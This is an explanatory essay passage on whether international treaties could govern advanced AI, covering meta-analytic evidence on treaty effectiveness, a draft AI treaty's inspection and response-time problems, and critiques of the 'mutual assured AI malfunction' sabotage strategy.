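*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties change what countries do. Its search of about 24,000 records found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

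The team also compared the designs of treaties outside trade and finance. Penalties were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, team members Poirier and Hoffman describe penalties as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. They think new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without penalties. Some may even do harm, because a repressive government can sign a human-rights treaty for the praise and then ignore it. Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to produce better results.

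This partly supports the inspection formula, p(L + b) > 1. Trade treaties carry their own penalty, since a country that breaks the rules can lose access to markets. Inspection deters nobody if violators lose nothing when caught. The result also counts against most of what governments have set up for AI, which is largely reporting, dialogue and voluntary standards.

But the average hides clear successes such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. The combined studies cover 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, out of more than 250,000 that exist. Poirier and Hoffman concede that some fields may lack enough rigorous studies. The method also converts each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a study detected an effect and tends to rise with the amount of data. Economists have long records of trade for nearly every country, but a security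 treaty may involve only a few countries and aim to prevent something that would rarely happen anyway, so a real effect would be hard to detect.

The apparent effect of penalties may also reflect which governments join, since governments accept tough penalties more readily when they already intend to comply. Political scientists have debated this problem for decades, and *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and still restrain them afterwards. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that studies found the largest effects when countries signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty took effect. Hoffman and colleagues think that negotiating changes how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.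 The finding on penalties is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show what would happen if sanctions were added to a treaty that the United States or China disliked.

Either country could answer sanctions with its own and could block action against itself in the draft's council. In practice, the main penalty for a violation would be that the other side stopped complying too. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended that way. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it and withdrew in 2019.

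An AI agreement might leave other countries less than five weeks to respond to a violation. The draft leaves data centres standing so that people can keep using existing AI. Under its assumptions about speed, a government that expelled the inspectors from a centre with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little time to respond, and that dismantling the chips and factories would give other countries perhaps a decade. They chose the looser rule because it seemed easier to accept. The draft mentions remote switches that would let the council disable chips, but these depend on hardware that isn't ready and on a council that might be deadlocked. Its last resort is for members to disrupt the project themselves.

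### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists would rely on that last resort from the beginning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence. It would hack the rival's training runs or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Fear of such attacks would deter both sides from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation between the United States and China.

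Each government acts in its own interest and uses spies it already employs, so this threat requires no signed agreement, trust or council with vetoes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat more stable by stating clearly which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on the steps that would come before violence, and building data centres away from cities. They would also keep advanced chips from terrorists.

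Critics doubt that governments could detect dangerous AI development. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem, since a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no visible trace. Nuclear deterrence relies on responding to an attack that everyone can detect, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to come before the event it is meant to prevent, based on evidence that may be wrong. If each of two governments had a 3% chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such mistake within ten years.

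Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who also study AI policy, argued in 2025 that sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because it could escalate into war. It may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran's enrichment soon recovered. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb, and he moved the work into secret plants. After the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium. An AI developer can also keep copies of its model in several places, which an enrichment plant can't do with its centrifuges.

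Supporters of relying on threats can fairly answer that a treaty also needs a threat behind it, and Scher and colleagues' draft provides for one. The plans differ mostly in what happens before an attack. Under the draft, both sides would know the limit, have inspectors in each other's data centres and go through a process for settling disputes, so a mistaken attack would be less likely. If governments are prepared to bomb each other's data centres, they have a strong reason to want those inspectors. Threats may be the more realistic starting point, but they seem a poor substitute for an agreement.

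They also leave every weaker country without a say. Kenya can't disable a data centre in Texas, even if it thinks the work there is very dangerous. Under the draft treaty it could at least ask for an inspection, although the United States or China could refuse it.
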